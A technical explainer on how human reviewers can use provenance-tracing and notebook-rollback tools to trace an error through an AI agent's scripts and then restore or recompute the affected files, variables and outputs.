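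A forward search shouldn't stop at the end of the script. The agent may have used `net.csv` in a later script to draw a chart, and the chart would then be wrong as well. provTraceR, another R package, handles a series of scripts. Boose and Lerner, in *Uses Provenance to Trace File Lineage for One or more R Scripts*, its manual, describe a command that lists the series' input files, its output files, and the files that one script passed to another:

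```r
prov.trace(c("net.R", "chart.R"))
```

Here `net.csv` would appear as an exchanged file. provTraceR works with whole files, so if `chart.R` drew five charts and used `net.csv` in only one, the reviewer would need provDebugR to find out which. For a mixture of Python and R scripts, the reviewer has to match the files by hash. Lerner and colleagues were working on translating noWorkflow's traces into their own format, which would let the same tools read both.

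### Is the trace readable?

The example has sixteen lines, so almost any record of it would be readable. Dey, Belhajjame and colleagues argue in *Linking Prospective and Retrospective Provenance in Scripts* that noWorkflow can record enough information to overwhelm users. Their test script reads two small weather files, picks one of two forecasting models and draws a plot. It has about 75 lines, many of them comments, yet noWorkflow's graph of one run has 125 nodes.

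Most of those nodes come from four loops that go through the data row by row, each adding about three nodes per row. Files with a thousand rows would therefore produce about 12,000 nodes. That is too many for anyone to read, and an agent's script may well process far more rows.

One remedy is to collapse parts of the graph. provViz, the R tools' graph viewer, marks the start and finish of each group of statements with green nodes. Clicking either one replaces the group with a single node. This works best with traces from rdt, because rdtLite already records each function call or loop as one statement.

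Another approach is to query the trace, as above, without viewing the whole graph. provViz combines the two approaches by letting a user right-click on a value to see only the nodes that depend on it. The size of the full graph then matters much less if the reviewer has a particular value or file to ask about, but a reviewer who only wants to know whether the agent did anything odd has no obvious place to start.

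Dey and colleagues propose a third remedy, which is to link the trace to steps that the script's author has declared. They use YesWorkflow, a tool that reads specially marked comments. For line 12 of the example, these might be:

```python
# @begin subtract_returns
# @in sales @as grossSales
# @in returns @as returnedGoods
# @out net @as netSales
net = [[s[0], float(s[1]) - float(r[1])] for s, r in zip(sales, returns)]
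# @end subtract_returns
```

YesWorkflow uses such comments to draw a diagram of the script's intended steps without running it. Dey and colleagues' program then simplifies the noWorkflow trace to match. It keeps only the variables and files named in the comments, and works out which of these depend on which others, directly or through hidden steps. It also removes links that skip over a named item. For example, if `net.csv` depends on `net` and `net` depends on `returns`, it drops the link from `returns` to `net.csv`. This reduced the weather script's graph from 125 nodes to 14, and the number would stay at 14 however many rows the files had.

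Scientists have to write these comments by hand, which may discourage many of them. An agent can write them along with the script with almost no extra work. The reviewer should treat them as the agent's account of its own work, since YesWorkflow doesn't check that a named variable exists. The reviewer can partly check them against the trace. If the agent declares that a step uses `returns` but the trace has no link from `returns` to the result, either the comment is wrong or the recorder missed something.

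The recorder can miss things. Dey and colleagues found that noWorkflow at the time did not always link a function's result to the right variable or record a change made with `list.append`. They had to fix the first problem before they could simplify the graph. A missing link is more dangerous in a small, tidy graph than in a large one because the small graph looks complete.

### Evidence from users

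Dey and colleagues didn't test their graphs on users, but Hu and colleagues ran a controlled study of their debugging tool, ProvBuild. It uses a noWorkflow trace to produce a shorter script with only the code that matters for a chosen function or variable. The user edits the shorter script, and ProvBuild copies the changes back into the original.

Twenty-one people took part: eight professional data scientists, eleven graduate students and two undergraduates. Each was given four scripts and had ten minutes to change each one so that it produced a specified output. They used ProvBuild for half the tasks and an ordinary text editor for the rest. The easy scripts had under 100 lines and the hard ones nearly 300. Before each task, participants memorised ten random numbers, and afterwards they recalled as many as they could. Hu and colleagues took better recall as a sign that the task had required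 less mental effort.

| | ProvBuild | Ordinary editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, easy tasks | 296 s | 359 s |
| Average time, hard tasks | 383 s | 487 s |
| Numbers recalled | 68% | 55% |
| Participants who ran out of time on a hard task | 1 | 3 |

Overall, ProvBuild cut the average time by about 20%, and the differences in time and recall were statistically significant. Everyone who finished a task got it right, so the study can't show whether ProvBuild reduces mistakes.

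The participants read a shortened script while ProvBuild used the trace in the background, so the study is good evidence that a trace can help people debug but weak evidence that people can read one easily. Hu and colleagues also compared ProvBuild with ordinary editing, not with an operating-system graph. A study could compare the two records directly by giving reviewers the same faulty run with either the trace or the graph, then measuring their speed and accuracy.

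The twelve volunteers who tried ProvBuild for a week came from the same group. Nine said that it saved time and made dependencies easier to find, and six said that it helped them understand their own workflow. Two worried that the shortened script might be incomplete. Only four used the tool more than once during the week, which suggests that people who praise a tool in a survey don't always use it regularly.

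There is some evidence of demand among notebook users. Fang, Chockchowwat and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Notebooks with Code+Data Space Versioning*, interviewed six data scientists before designing a tool for moving between earlier states of a notebook. Three asked for a way to see the lineage of variables. One explained that pasted code can overwrite variables in a way that is hard to track. This is even harder for a reviewer who inherits a notebook from an agent, because the reviewer did not paste the code.

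### Asking a language model

A reviewer who knows neither Prolog nor SQL could ask a language model to write the query. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, published in September 2025, tested this on records of scientific workflows. The paper's system sends the model a summary of the fields, with a few sample values, rather than the records themselves, and the model writes a query that runs on the records. The length of the prompt therefore doesn't depend on the number of records.

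The test had 20 questions with known correct queries. GPT and Claude, which were also among the models tested, scored the answers from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average rose from 0.06 with basic instructions to 0.97 with worked examples, the summary of fields and guidelines. The guidelines, which gave simple advice such as which field to use when filtering by time, helped most. Each judge seemed to score its own model slightly higher, with GPT-4 receiving 0.97 from the GPT judge and 0.91 from the Claude judge.

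These scores aren't error rates, and they describe models that are now well out of date, but newer models may still make the same kind of mistake. Questions about how data flowed between steps were among the hardest, and a reviewer of `net.csv` would ask such questions. In a live demonstration on ethanol, a scientist asked for the number of atoms in the parent molecule. The system answered 81 instead of 9 because it had added up the atoms in every molecule and fragment. The answer alone doesn't reveal this mistake, but the query would contain a sum. Displaying the query with the answer is therefore worthwhile, as is testing the system on a few questions with known answers before relying on it.

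A language model can also help rebuild provenance that nobody recorded. *AgentTrails*, from July 2026, starts with an agent's log of tool calls. It adds a link when a later call contains a file name, web address or identifier that an earlier call produced. Weaker evidence, such as a shared column name, produces only a candidate link. A language model then suggests corrections, and the program rejects any that refer to a missing item or place a result before its source. The finished graph distinguishes exact links, candidate links and the model's edits.

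In the example, AgentTrails could probably link the call that wrote `script.py` to the call that ran it, and `net.csv` to a later call that mentions it by name. It has no record of the variables inside the run, so it would have to infer from the script's text that the script used `returns.csv` to make `net.csv`. To test AgentTrails, its developers marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs. They call the early results promising but give no error rate. Until they publish one, a reviewer should treat the inferred links as suggestions about where to look.

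### Restoring files

Having traced the error in both directions, the reviewer can decide what to do with each file:

| File | Affected by the wrong figure? | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| `returns.csv` | It is the source | Correct 450 to 45, or restore yesterday's copy |
| `net.csv` | Yes | Compute it again from the corrected file |
| `rates_clean.csv` | No | Leave it |
| `old.csv` | No | Leave it compressed |
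| A chart drawn from `net.csv` | Yes | Draw it again |

By default, `now restore` uses noWorkflow's saved copies to return everything to its state before the chosen trial. Running `now restore 2` would be a mistake here. It would bring back yesterday's `net.csv`, but it would also revert `rates_clean.csv`, which had nothing wrong with it, and keep the faulty `returns.csv`, which already contained 450 when trial 2 began.

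The command can also restore individual files, including outputs. The reviewer could restore `returns.csv` from trial 1 if nobody had added genuine new returns to it since then. Otherwise it is better to correct the one figure by hand.

If the script has changed since its last run, `now restore` first saves the current version as a backup trial. Murta and colleagues mention this backup only for the script, so anyone restoring a whole trial should copy the folder first. In R, the provSummarizeR package marks each recorded file as unchanged, changed or missing since the run. Restoring the old copy of a changed file could erase someone's later work.

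`old.csv` is a different problem. If the whole run was unwanted, the reviewer will want it back, but noWorkflow recorded only the command that started `gzip`. What the reviewer can recover depends on when someone made a copy:

| Moment | `old.csv` | `old.csv.gz` | What a copy could still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before line 16 | Present | Absent | The original |
| After line 16 | Deleted | Present | The compressed version |
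| After the agent tidies up | Deleted | Deleted | Nothing |

By the time `subprocess.run` returns, `old.csv` is gone, so a recorder that copies files after each statement is too late. The file can still be recovered by decompressing `old.csv.gz`, unless the agent later deletes the archive to save space or a fault damages it. If line 16 had started a program that shrinks images by discarding detail, the original couldn't be recovered even from an intact output file.

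The copy therefore has to exist before `gzip` starts. A Python audit hook could copy any file that the command names, but it would miss files that the other program chose, for example when the command names only a folder. Copying the working folder before each tool call is more reliable. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot of a folder almost instantly if someone has set this up.

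### Restoring variables in a live session

Restoring files doesn't change what a notebook holds in memory. If an agent loaded the faulty figures into `returns` in one cell and used them in ten more, the variables keep their wrong values after someone corrects the file. The usual solution is to restart the interpreter and rerun the cells in the right order, which may take a long time.

*Kishu* (Li, Chockchowwat and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that returns a notebook's variables to an earlier state without a restart. After each cell runs, Kishu saves the variables that the cell changed. To go back, it loads only the variables that differ between the current and earlier states.

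Kishu saves and restores variables together if they share any object, and calls such a group a co-variable. For example, after `backup = rates`, both names refer to the same list. If a tool saved and reloaded them separately, the notebook would end up with two lists, and a later change to `rates` would no longer affect `backup`.

Some objects can't be saved to a file, such as a generator partway through producing its values. To restore one, Kishu reloads the saved inputs of the cell that made it and reruns the cell. This doesn't reproduce the object exactly if the cell used random numbers.

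Li and colleagues tested Kishu on 146 types of object from data-science libraries. It detected every change, although for 14 types it sometimes reported a change when there was none, which wastes space but does no harm. The code for saving another 12 types is faulty, so a restored object may differ from the original without any error message. Users can list such types, and Kishu will recompute those objects instead.

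They also compared Kishu with CRIU, a Linux tool that saves the memory of a whole process. This is a rare direct comparison between recording at the level of the language and at the level of the operating system:

| | Kishu | CRIU |
|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Groups of variables | Pages of memory |
| Going back | Replaces the variables that differ | Stops the process and loads a saved one |
| Time to undo a cell | Under a second in every test | Up to 36 times as long as Kishu in its incremental mode |
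| Distributed or graphics-card data | Handled in the tests | Failed |

In one notebook, a cell had dropped a column from a small table. Kishu restored the column in 0.4 seconds, but CRIU and the other tools that load the complete state took at least 6 seconds. Kishu's advantage shrinks when most of the data is in one group. If a list holds ten large arrays and a cell changes one of them, Kishu saves all ten, while CRIU's incremental mode saves only the memory that changed.

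Saving with Kishu after every cell added at most 15.5% to the running time of the eight test notebooks. Detecting the changes accounted for about 2 percentage points or less, because Kishu compares the variables between cells and doesn't follow the code while it runs. IPyFlow, which follows the code, added 231% to one short notebook. Kishu can therefore let users undo a cell without slowing the notebook much, but it doesn't record which line of the cell caused the problem.

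Fang and colleagues built Kishuboard, an interface on top of Kishu that lets a user restore earlier variables and keep the current code, or restore both. Keeping the code is useful after fixing a mistake, because the corrected cells can then run on the old variables. In their user studies, Kishuboard improved productivity, especially when cells took a long time to rerun.

Unlike a human user, an agent has a conversation that still contains the output of the undone cells, so the model may go on using a number that no longer exists in the notebook. Whoever rolls back the variables should tell the model what changed or remove the messages containing that output. Rolling back variables also doesn't restore files, so if one of the undone cells wrote `net.csv`, the wrong file is still on disk.

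### Running only the affected lines again

After correcting `returns.csv`, the reviewer needs a new `net.csv`. Running the whole script again would write that file, then fail on line 16 because `old.csv` no longer exists. If line 16 sent an email instead, the rerun would send a second one.

ProvBuild's method avoids this. It replaces variables that the change doesn't affect with their recorded values, and keeps only the code that depends on the change. For the example, with the definitions of `load` and `save` left out, the result should look something like this:

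```python
sales = [['apples', '120'], ['pears', '80']]
returns = load("returns.csv")
net = [[s[0], float(s[1]) - float(r[1])] for s, r in zip(sales, returns)]
save("net.csv", net)
```

The lines that handle `rates` and run `gzip` are gone. The new `net.csv` gives 35 for pears.

A trace covers only the branch that ran, but a corrected input may send the script down the other one. ProvBuild therefore copies the complete `if` statement from the original script into the short script. If the new branch calls a function that the short script lacks, Python stops with an error, and ProvBuild adds the function and runs the script again.

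Hu and colleagues measured the time saved on the eleven scripts they had collected:

| What changed | Share of lines kept, on average | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the output | 26% | 1.8 to 39 times |
| A function's parameter | 58% | 2.5 times on average |
| An input file or variable | 77% | 1.2 times on average |

Running the short script saves the least time when an input was wrong, because most of a script usually depends on its inputs. For an agent's script, leaving out the side effects may matter more than speed. The method is correct only if the script gives the same result each time and noWorkflow has recorded every dependency. Given the gaps that Dey and colleagues found, it would be wise to run the short script in a copy of the folder and check the new file before replacing the old one.

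A simpler alternative is to have the agent split its work into several small scripts from the start. `make` can then rerun only the scripts whose input files have changed. Someone has to list each script's inputs and outputs, but the agent can do that as it writes the scripts.

### What a stored copy can't reverse

All of these methods work on things the reviewer controls. They can't recall an email, and restoring `net.csv` does nothing for a customer who has already received the wrong figures. For such effects, the most a trace can do is help someone repair the damage:

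| Effect | What the trace may contain | What someone can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A sent message | The call, with the recipient and text | Send a correction |
| A payment | The call, with the amount and account | Ask for a refund or make a reverse payment |
| A write to a remote database | The call and the reply | Ask the database's owner to restore the old value |
| A password or private file sent to an outside server | The call, perhaps with the data | Change the password and warn those affected |

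noWorkflow records the functions that a script called to use a network or database, but Murta and colleagues note that it doesn't record the network activity or database access directly. If the script called `send_email(address, text)`, the arguments show who needs a correction. But if it started a separate program to send the message, the trace contains only the command that started it.

Many databases, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, which Li and colleagues mention, can return to their state at an earlier moment. This is a server feature, and the agent's reviewer may not have access to it. Restoring the whole database would also erase everything other people have written since that moment. It is usually better to reverse the single change, which requires the old value. An agent's script can save that value by reading the record before overwriting it. If it doesn't, the script trace alone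 can't supply the value afterward.

The forward search from `returns.csv` should therefore include calls that send data out, as well as files. If the agent emailed `net.csv` to three people, the reviewer can easily correct the file but needs the trace to find out who received it. When a tool call's effects can't be undone, the agent's software can hold the call until a person approves it.
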